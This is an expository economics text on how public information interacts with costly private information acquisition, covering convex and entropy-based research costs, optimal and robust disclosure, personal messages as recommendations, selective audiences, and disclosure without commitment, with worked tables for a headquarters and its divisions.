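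Public information doesn't always crowd out private information gathering. *The Crowding-In Effect of Public Information on Private Information Acquisition* describes a financial market in which a free public signal draws market makers' attention away from the flow of orders. An informed trader can then trade more heavily without moving the price, which makes private information more valuable. In that model, demand for private information rises and then falls as the public signal improves.

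### Why the savings can outweigh the harm

The next table uses r = 0.75 and k = 0.04. The agents' coordination terms cancel, leaving an adaptation loss of 1 − r times the expected squared gap between action and state.

| Public precision τ_y | Private precision bought | Adaptation loss | Research cost | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
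| 1 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| 1.25 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

Better public information moves agents' actions further from the state, but agents save more in research costs than they lose from this. Colombo and Femminis prove that with a constant price, each unit of free public precision lowers the total loss by exactly k while agents still buy their own information. After they stop buying, more public precision helps because it is their only source of information.

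This result depends on how the principal weighs mistakes against research costs. A squared error of 1 reduces the agents' total payoff by 1 − r, or 0.25 in the example. The savings outweigh the harm as long as the principal's loss from such an error is below (1 − r)/r, which is 0.33 here. If that loss were 1, publishing a signal of precision 1.25 would raise the total loss from 0.40 to 0.80. A headquarters whose products suffer badly from poor adaptation therefore can't use the savings to justify publishing.

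Public precision may cost money as well. Let c be the cost per agent of one unit. While agents are still buying, another public unit changes the total loss by c − k. If c is below k, Colombo and Femminis find that the principal should choose a total public precision of

τ_y = √[(1 − r)/c],

at which agents buy nothing. With c = 0.01 this precision is 5, and the total loss falls from 0.25 to 0.10. Since a survey costs the same however many divisions use it, c is likely to be low in a large company.

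A large public investment can be worthwhile even when c is somewhat above k. At c = 0.05, a public signal of precision 1.25 raises the total loss from 0.25 to 0.26, but one of precision 2.24 lowers it to 0.22. If agents start with almost no information, publishing can lower the total loss in this example for any c below 0.0625. A headquarters that tries a small report first could therefore wrongly conclude that a bigger one isn't worth its cost.

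Colombo, Femminis and Pavan show that agents don't generally gather the right amount of information, even when they make the best use of what they have. For example, if dispersion in actions directly harms others, each agent ignores that harm and does too little research. In that case, public information makes the shortage worse by crowding out private research, so it is worth less than it would be if private precision were fixed. *Investment Subsidies with Spillovers and Endogenous Private Information* (Colombo, Femminis and Pavan, 2025) shows that a suitable subsidy can lead firms to both collect and use information in society's interest.

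### Linear and convex costs

Each gain in precision often costs more than the last. A division might use its cheapest sources first and then have to commission special studies. Ui (2014), in *The Social Value of Public Information with Convex Costs of Information Acquisition*, studied convex costs of private precision, where each further unit costs at least as much as the last. More public precision lowers the agents' total loss for every r and every level of public precision if and only if the cost is linear over the relevant range. If the cost is strictly convex, more public precision can raise the total loss.

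This is because agents cut their research less when its cost is convex than when its price per unit is constant. At a constant price, each unit they drop saves the same amount. With a convex cost, they drop the most expensive units first, and the remaining units are cheaper and so more worth keeping. They therefore save less and still hold private information that they underweight.

The following table keeps r at 0.75 but uses the convex cost 0.00008τ_x⁴. As before, agents without a public signal buy five units, and the last unit costs about 0.04.

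| Public precision τ_y | Private precision bought | Adaptation loss | Research cost | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 4.29 | 0.078 | 0.027 | 0.105 |
| 1 | 3.74 | 0.082 | 0.016 | 0.098 |
| 1.25 | 3.51 | 0.081 | 0.012 | 0.093 |

The first half unit of public precision now reduces private precision by 0.7 units instead of 2. It saves 0.023 in research but raises the adaptation loss by 0.028.

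Let e be the percentage by which the price of the next unit rises when private precision rises by one percent. It is 0 for a linear cost and 3 in the table. When e is constant, a small increase in public precision lowers the total loss if

τ_y/τ_x > (1 − r)[2r − 1 − 2(1 − r)/e].

If e is very large, agents hardly change their research, and the condition reduces to the one for fixed private precision. As e approaches 0, the right-hand side becomes negative and more public precision always helps. More public precision can do harm only if the public signal is poor and r exceeds (e + 2)/(2e + 2), which is 3/4 for a quadratic cost and 5/8 for the cost in the table. In the example, the total loss peaks at a public precision of 0.37, about a twelfth of the private precision.

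Ui separates the public signal's direct effect from its effect through research. The direct effect is harmful when agents put a weight above 1/(2r) on their private signals. When that weight is above 1/2, they also do more research than would minimize their total loss, partly because each wants to match the others better than the average agent does, and these gains cancel out. Since 1/(2r) is more than 1/2, crowding out research always brings some benefit when the direct effect is harmful, but only a linear cost guarantees that the benefit is large enough to offset the harm.

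### The best public precision for other payoffs

Ui's *Optimal and Robust Disclosure of Public Information* (2022) extends the analysis to any quadratic measure of welfare. As in his work with Yoshizawa, welfare is ζ times the idiosyncratic variance of actions plus η times their common variance, but he now subtracts the cost of research. The effect of public precision on welfare has the same sign as a weighted average of its effect under a linear cost (weight 1) and its effect under fixed private precision (weight e).

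Suppose private precision τ_x costs kτ_x^(1+e)/(1 + e), and agents choose their expectation of α times the average action plus b times the state. Define

η₀ = 2(1 − α)[(1 + e)ζ − 1]/(3e + 2).

The best public precision, when the principal can provide any amount for free, is as follows.

| Condition | Effect of more public precision on welfare | Best public precision |
|---|---|---|
| η > 0 and η > η₀ | Always raises it | Infinite |
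| 0 < η < η₀ | Lowers it below τ̄, raises it above | Zero or infinite |
| η < 0 and η < η₀ | Always lowers it | Zero |
| η₀ < η < 0 | Raises it below τ̄, lowers it above | τ̄, or zero if τ̄ is negative |

In the second row, an infinite precision is certain to be best if τ̄ is zero or negative. With τ_θ now denoting the precision of the agents' prior belief separately, the turning point for a linear cost is

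τ̄ = b/√k − τ_θ,

the public precision at which agents stop buying. For a convex cost it is

τ̄ = b/√(kt^e) − (1 − α)t − τ_θ,

where t is the private precision that agents buy at the turning point:

t = {beη/[2√k(1 − α)((1 − α)((1 + e)ζ − 1) − (1 + e)η)]}^(2/(e+2)).

The last row of the table covers cases in which the principal should publish information it would prefer the agents not to have. In the advertising example, news about the number of customers who already drink something else lowers profit. Suppose the figures are the same as before and each division can research this number at a price of 1/32 per unit of precision. If the headquarters publishes nothing, each division buys 3 units.

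| Public precision | Harm from better-informed advertising | Research cost | Total loss of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.225 | 0.094 | 0.319 |
| 3 | 0.225 | 0 | 0.225 |
| Infinite | 0.300 | 0 | 0.300 |

Headquarters can't keep the divisions uninformed, so it should give them exactly the information they would have acquired on their own. Even full disclosure is better than no disclosure here, although no disclosure would be best if the divisions couldn't do research.

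Competition between producers can fall in the second row. In Ui's example, many firms each choose an output a, which costs a² to make, and the price falls by δ for each unit of average output. If the research cost is linear, more public precision always raises total profit. If it is quadratic, more public precision can lower total profit when δ is above 3, and providing no public information is best when δ is above a threshold that is at least 6.

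### When the principal doesn't know the agents' costs

A headquarters may not know what research costs its divisions, so Ui also studies a *robust* policy, which chooses the public precision that gives the best result under the least favorable convex cost. That cost is linear. If agents buy the same precision under a linear cost and a nonlinear convex one, and the last unit costs the same under both, the total is higher under the linear cost because every earlier unit costs as much as the last.

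Full disclosure is robust if and only if η is positive. This condition holds for every δ in both Morris and Shin's game and the game of competing producers. In both, public precision can do harm under some convex costs, but it always improves the worst case. Ui offers this as a new argument for central bank transparency. The argument is persuasive only for a principal that cares about the worst case. A principal that can't make its own signal very precise, and knows its agents face steep research costs, may still do better to disclose nothing.

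If η is negative and no greater than 2(1 − α)(ζ − 1)/3, the robust policy is silence. If η is negative but above that level, the answer depends on an upper limit K on the private precision agents might buy. The robust precision is then

(1 − α)[2(1 − α)(ζ − 1)/η − 3]K − τ_θ,

or zero if this is negative. In the advertising example, a headquarters that knows only that no division would ever buy more than 3 units should publish a signal of precision 6. That is twice the best level when it knows the price is 1/32.

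### When agents can choose what to learn

Ui (2022), in *Impacts of Public Information on Flexible Information Acquisition*, replaces the price per unit of precision with a cost based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. Agents can choose any kind of signal about their target, the mix of the state and the average action that they want to match. Eliminating a share R of the target's variance costs (m/2)ln[1/(1 − R)], where m sets the price of information. Each halving of the remaining variance then costs the same. With a constant price per unit of precision, each halving would cost twice as much as the last. Under the entropy cost, each additional unit of precision therefore costs less than the one before, whereas under a convex cost it would cost more.

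When agents want to match each other's actions, public information crowds out private information more than it would under a linear cost. More public precision then reduces the total information each agent has about the state. It leaves the total unchanged if agents don't care about each other's actions, and raises it if they want to differ.

Let T be the public precision including the prior. While agents are doing research, T and R satisfy

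T = (2b²/m)(1 − R)/(1 − αR)².

To find the best policy, first calculate B = ζ − (1 − 2α)η/(1 − α)². Set R* = 1 − 1/B if B is above 1 and R* = 0 otherwise, and let T* be the value of T that goes with R*. If the prior is less precise than T*, the optimum is as follows:

- Full disclosure is best if η > 0 and ζ − 1 < 2η/(1 − α) + ln[1/(1 − R*)].
- A total public precision of T* is best if η < 0, or if ζ − 1 is greater than the right-hand side above.

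Silence is never optimal under this assumption, because agents who start with very little information buy a lot of it, and their costs grow without limit as the prior becomes vaguer. If the cost of precision is convex, the rising marginal cost keeps their spending bounded, so silence can be optimal.

In Morris and Shin's game, public precision can now do harm when r is above about 0.38, compared with 0.5 when private precision is fixed. The range in which it does harm can be narrow, however. At r = 0.5, the total loss rises only as T goes from 0.48/m to 0.50/m, where agents stop doing research. (Both of Ui's 2022 papers describe welfare in this game as minus the mean squared error, but their values of ζ and η correspond to 1 − r times that error, as in the tables above.)

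Flexible learning also reverses the results for firms. More precise public information always raises the net profit of competing producers, but it can lower the net profit of firms whose investments reinforce each other if α is above 1/2. In such games, agents may do a lot of research or none in response to the same public signal, and Ui assumes that they settle on the outcome that is best for welfare.

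### When reading public information is costly

Even free reports take time to read. In *Public Communication and Information Acquisition*, Chahrour (2013) studies an authority that releases n equally precise signals about one state. Each agent decides how many to read, at a fixed cost per signal, but can't coordinate with others on which ones. An agent who reads only some of the signals sees a random selection.

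Suppose the state and the noise in each signal have variance 1, reading a signal lowers an agent's payoff by 0.01, and agents have no private information. The agents and the principal both put weight 0.8 on matching the average action and 0.2 on matching the state. Agents read every signal if the principal releases 9 or fewer. If it releases 12, they read 7.5 on average, and if it releases 20, they read 6.25. (Chahrour treats the number as continuous.) Once agents stop reading everything, each signal reaches only some of them and becomes less useful for predicting what others will do. This makes every signal less worth reading, including those that agents would have read if fewer had been released.

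The best number of signals to release is about 3.5, below the 9 that agents would read. The total loss, including reading costs, is 0.08 with 3.5 signals, 0.11 with 9 and 0.20 with none. An agent whose colleagues read nine signals has to read as many to predict their actions, although all of them would be better off if fewer were released.

Chahrour finds that the authority should limit the number of signals but make each one as precise as possible. This holds even when agents care more about matching than the authority does, provided the authority also chooses the number of signals well. When attention is costly but precision is free, a headquarters should therefore combine its findings into a few accurate reports instead of issuing many rough ones.

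## Alternatives to one noisy public signal

So far, a principal whose agents react badly to its information could only add noise, leave facts out or publish fewer reports. It can also tell different agents different things, or tell only some of them. With two divisions, personal messages bring the headquarters' loss close to what it would be if the headquarters chose both recipes itself. But these methods work only if agents don't compare messages, and some methods also require the principal to keep to a rule it would later like to break.

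### Messages as recommendations

A principal could send private messages in endless ways. In 2013, Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris simplified the choice by treating each message as a recommended action. An agent follows a recommendation if it matches the action the agent would choose knowing only that recommendation and the rule behind it. Such recommendations can produce every outcome that other messages could.

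Suppose the two drinks divisions care only about adapting (β = 0), and their local states are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Division i follows the recommendation aᵢ if aᵢ = E[xᵢ | aᵢ]. Multiplying both sides by aᵢ and taking the average gives

Var(aᵢ) = Cov(aᵢ, xᵢ).

With normal variables, the expectation is proportional to aᵢ, so this one equation is also sufficient for the division to obey. If agents respond to each other, the equation also includes the covariances between their actions.

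The August 2025 version of *LQG Information Design*, which Ui wrote with Masaki Miyashita, turns this idea into an optimization problem. The designer chooses the variances and covariances of all actions and states. The designer's expected payoff is a weighted sum of these numbers, and the obedience conditions are linear equations in them. The only other requirement is that the covariance matrix be positive semidefinite, so that no weighted sum of actions and states has a negative variance. This is a *semidefinite program*, which standard software can solve. When the states are normally distributed, the designer can always do as well with normally distributed messages as with any other kind.

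The solution attaches a price, or Lagrange multiplier, to each agent's obedience condition. Normal messages are optimal exactly when suitable prices exist for which actions a and states θ, measured from their means, satisfy

A·a = B·θ,

where the matrices A and B depend on the payoffs and the prices. If A is invertible, the states determine the actions exactly, so the messages contain no noise. If B has full column rank, anyone who saw all the actions could work out the states, even if each agent knows only part of them.

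These results imply that the best messages to the two divisions are noiseless and symmetric. The headquarters sends x₁ + kx₂ to division 1 and x₂ + kx₁ to division 2. With β̃ = 1, the best k is about 0.72, and division 1 chooses 0.66x₁ + 0.47x₂. The table compares the expected losses with those from Tamura's best public signal.

| Headquarters' weight β̃ | Best public signal | Best personal messages | Headquarters sets both recipes |
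|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

At β̃ = 1/4, public news about the regional difference leaves the loss unchanged, while personal messages nearly halve it. Personal messages avoid the trade-off between informing the divisions and making their expectations move together. With the messages for β̃ = 1, the variance of each posterior mean is 0.66 and the covariance between them is 0.63. These add up to about 1.29, whereas under a public rule that treats the divisions alike the sum is at most 1. Each message gives more weight to the recipient's own region, but neither division can separate its own taste from the other's.

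The divisions must not talk to each other, because if they compare their two figures, they can solve for both local states, and the loss rises from 0.82 to 4.

### When the designer wants what is best for the agents

Miyashita and Ui apply their method to a designer who maximizes the agents' total payoff. Agent i earns

(θᵢ + g × sum of neighbors' actions) × aᵢ − aᵢ²/2,

so the best action is the expected value of the term in parentheses. If g is positive, actions are complements, and each agent wants to do more when its neighbors do more. If g is negative, they are substitutes. In equilibrium an agent's expected payoff is half the variance of its action, plus a constant that no message can change.

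When all agents face the same state and have interchangeable positions in the network, the designer should reveal everything to everyone if actions are complements or weak substitutes. If all n agents are linked, full revelation is best as long as g is at least −1/(n + 1), which is −1/3 for two agents.

With stronger substitutes, agents who all know the state crowd each other. Suppose two divisions promote their drinks in the same shops, with g = −0.5, and the state θ is the strength of demand, with variance 1. The best messages are θ + ε for one division and θ − ε for the other, where ε also has variance 1. Each message halves the uncertainty about demand. Because the two messages are uncorrelated, a division learns nothing about what the other will do, and it spends half the value of its message. The noise cancels in total spending, which always equals θ.

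| What the two divisions learn | Total expected payoff |
|---|---|
| The exact state | 0.44 |
| The state plus independent noise of variance 1 | 0.32 |
| The state plus noise that cancels out | 0.50 |
| One learns the exact state, the other nothing | 0.50 |

The gain comes from the correlation between the two errors, since independent noise of any size does worse here than full revelation. At g = −0.8, the best messages remove only an eighth of each division's uncertainty, but the total payoff is 0.78, compared with 0.31 under full revelation. These messages are mostly noise, but the noise helps because it pushes the divisions in opposite directions and each division knows this.

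Miyashita and Ui also link the best policy to the network's *chromatic number*, the smallest number of colors needed to color the agents so that no two linked agents share one. Suppose the total effect of neighbors on each of ten agents is −0.6. If all ten are linked to each other, full revelation is best. If they form a ring, two colors are enough, and each agent should learn only a third of the variance. On a ring, the designer can add noise to every second agent's message and subtract the same noise from the rest, so that linked agents always receive opposite noise. No pattern can do this for every pair in a fully linked group.

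These results assume a shared state. If the agents' states differ, even slightly, full revelation is best only when g is zero, so complements no longer guarantee it. Noise also becomes unnecessary, because news about other agents' states can take its place. For two agents with independent states, the best message to agent 1 is again θ₁ + kθ₂, and the obedience condition leads to

k³ + k = 2g.

With g = 0.5, k is 0.68 and the total payoff is 2.39, compared with 2.22 under full revelation. Fully informed agents would act in proportion to θ₁ + 0.5θ₂ and θ₂ + 0.5θ₁. The blended messages make their actions more alike. This benefits both agents, but neither takes the other's benefit into account.

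### What a public-only rule costs

Central banks and listed companies often have to tell everyone the same thing. Miyashita and Ui (2024), in *On the Pettis Integral Approach to Large Population Games*, measure the loss from this restriction in a very large population. All agents face the same state θ, which has variance 1, and each agent's action equals its expectation of θ plus g times its expectation of the average action, where g is below 1.

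Consider a designer who tells a share m of the agents the exact state and tells the rest nothing. The informed agents choose θ/(1 − gm), and the designer's payoff is

(Am − Bm²)/(1 − gm)².

A is the value the designer places on the variance of individual actions plus the value it places on their covariance with the state. B is g times the second of these values, minus the value of covariance between different agents' actions. The paper proves that no other messages, however elaborate, can beat the best choice of m. An intermediate share is best when A is positive and B exceeds (1 + g)A/2, and the share is then

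m* = A/(2B − gA).

A public signal that removes a share R of the variance yields (A − B)R/(1 − g)². This is linear in R, so the best public signal is again either exact or uninformative. It is strictly worse than informing the share m* whenever m* lies between 0 and 1.

In the paper's example, many firms sell the same product at a price of θ minus γ times average output, and each firm's cost is half the square of its output. A trade association that wants to maximize total profit should publish θ if γ is at most 1 and otherwise inform only a share 1/γ of the firms. At γ = 4, information raises expected profit per firm by 0.031 if a quarter of the firms are informed and by 0.020 if θ is published. Informing a quarter keeps the price higher because average output rises by 1/8 for each unit increase in θ, instead of 1/5. The paper measures consumers' gains by squared average output. An authority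 that gives these gains and profits equal weight should publish θ for any γ up to 5.

In this model, the association earns the same profit whether it gives a few firms an exact signal or gives every firm its own noisy signal with a revealed share of m*. At γ = 4, the noise is independent across firms and has three times the variance of the state. Miyashita and Ui note that informing a few firms requires no noise and works for any distribution of the state, but an uninformed firm can then learn the state by asking just one informed firm. With noisy signals, it would have to collect many of them. The association can make selective disclosure fair by choosing the recipients by lot.

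### Partial audiences when agents have their own signals

Selective disclosure also changes the debate about Morris and Shin's game, in which agents overreact to public news because they expect everyone else to use it. Cornand and Heinemann proposed in 2008 that a central bank could limit how many people receive its signal instead of making the signal less precise. Hüning and Meub (2016), in *Optimal Public Information Dissemination*, restate the model. Every agent has a private signal of precision τ_x, but only a share P also sees the bank's signal, of precision τ_y. An informed agent gives the bank's signal a weight of

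τ_y/[τ_y + (1 − rP)τ_x].

If P is small, this weight is close to the best one for estimating the state, because an agent who knows that few others have seen the news has little reason to use it to predict what others will do. Informing a few agents therefore always lowers the total loss, however poor the signal.

Cornand and Heinemann found that the bank should exclude some agents when τ_y/τ_x is below 3r − 1. Minimizing the expected loss in that case gives a best share of

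P* = (τ_y + τ_x)/(3rτ_x),

and a loss per agent of [1 − τ_y/(4rτ_x)]/τ_x. The table uses r = 0.75 and τ_x = 1, as before. Silence leads to a loss of 1.

| Precision τ_y | Loss if all see the signal | Best share P* | Loss at the best share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.25 | 0.47 | 0.98 |
| 0.125 | 1.33 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.67 |

If the bank chooses its audience well, the loss falls steadily as the signal becomes more precise. Cornand and Heinemann concluded that the bank should always make its signal as precise as it can, but shouldn't always give it to everyone. Morris and Shin's case for imprecision or silence depends on the assumption that the bank must reach everybody or nobody.

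Hüning and Meub also consider news that spreads. Informed agents act first, and the others act after receiving a noisier copy of the bank's signal from the media or from watching the first group. Let ρ be the share of the copy's error variance that comes from the bank's own error. If ρ is 0, the copy is useless and the earlier results hold. If ρ is 1, everyone in effect sees the signal. Because the informed agents expect the news to reach the others, they put more weight on the signal, so the bank should inform fewer people at the start. With equal precisions and r close to 1, Hüning and Meub put the best share of agents to inform at 0.38 for ρ = 0.5 and 0.28 for ρ = 0.75, compared with 0.67 when news doesn't spread.

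These figures rely on the simplifying assumption that each group uses its own reaction to the news to predict how strongly the other reacts. Solving the game without this assumption supports the direction of the result but changes some of the numbers. With r = 0.75, equal precisions and ρ = 0.5, the best share falls from 0.89 to about 0.67, while the expected loss stays at about 0.67.

Hüning and Meub also find that when ρ is above 0.5, the bank may do better to reveal nothing than to issue a very imprecise signal, even if it chooses the first audience well. A bank that can't stop its news from spreading faces the situation Morris and Shin describe, in which an imprecise public signal can do harm.

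### When the principal cannot commit

All these rules depend on the headquarters following its announced rule after it sees the facts. Announcing the average local state doesn't require this commitment. If both divisions believe the headquarters' figure for the average, they both choose it, and an error of e in the figure adds 2e² to the headquarters' loss. The headquarters therefore has no reason to lie, whatever the coordination weights are.

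The personal messages require commitment from the headquarters. At β̃ = 1, if both regions' tastes are one unit above their mean, the messages lead both divisions to choose recipes about 1.13 units above the mean. The headquarters would prefer one unit, so it would be tempted to report lower figures.

*Conceal to Coordinate* (Banerjee, Kim and Mangla, 2017) studies a manager who can share what she knows only by talking. She and her employees each decide whether to invest in a project whose quality θ is high or low, and each has a noisy private signal about it. An employee who invests earns θ if the manager also invests and θ − 1 if she doesn't. The manager also gains when more employees invest with her. Once she decides to invest, she wants them to invest no matter how strong her evidence is, so they can't believe any claim she makes about its strength. In every equilibrium in which she invests,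 her message reveals only that she will invest.

This vague message can be better for everyone than a commitment to reveal her signal exactly. The manager invests more often when she can't commit, and employees gain when she invests alongside them. This gain outweighs the lost information if her payoffs are close to theirs, but employees can be better off with full disclosure if she has a strong bias toward joint investment. Banerjee and colleagues compare the vague message only with full disclosure, so they don't show that commitment itself is harmful. A manager who could commit to any rule could commit to the same vague message. Their model also has two states and yes-or-no decisions, whereas in the quadratic model small changes in belief produce small changes in action.

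Members of an organization may instead hold facts that they can prove, such as audited sales figures. Hagenbach and Koessler ask when members will reveal such facts voluntarily, given quadratic losses and different ideal actions. Suppose division 1 knows the taste for sweetness, which matters to both divisions, and always wants a recipe two units sweeter than division 2 does. It would like division 2 to overestimate that taste. If it proves only that the taste is at least 10, division 2 can assume that it is exactly 10. If the taste is in fact higher, division 1 gains by proving so, and it therefore reveals everything.

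Hagenbach and Koessler prove that full revelation is an equilibrium whenever the gaps between members' ideal actions are the same in every state. This holds for any prior beliefs and for both public and private disclosure, and full information is then best for all members. If the gaps vary, full revelation is still an equilibrium as long as the members' facts are independent and each ideal action always moves in one direction as any given fact changes. Full revelation may fail if the facts are correlated or an ideal action first rises and then falls.

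The same reasoning can hurt a headquarters that would gain from silence. Take β = 0 and β̃ = 1 again, with the average public, and suppose that the headquarters can prove the regional difference, which has a known maximum size, but can't commit to a rule. If the divisions treat silence as no news, the headquarters stays silent and loses 1 on average. If they take silence to mean that the difference is as large as possible, the headquarters does better by always proving the true difference, and it loses 4 on average. Both outcomes are equilibria.
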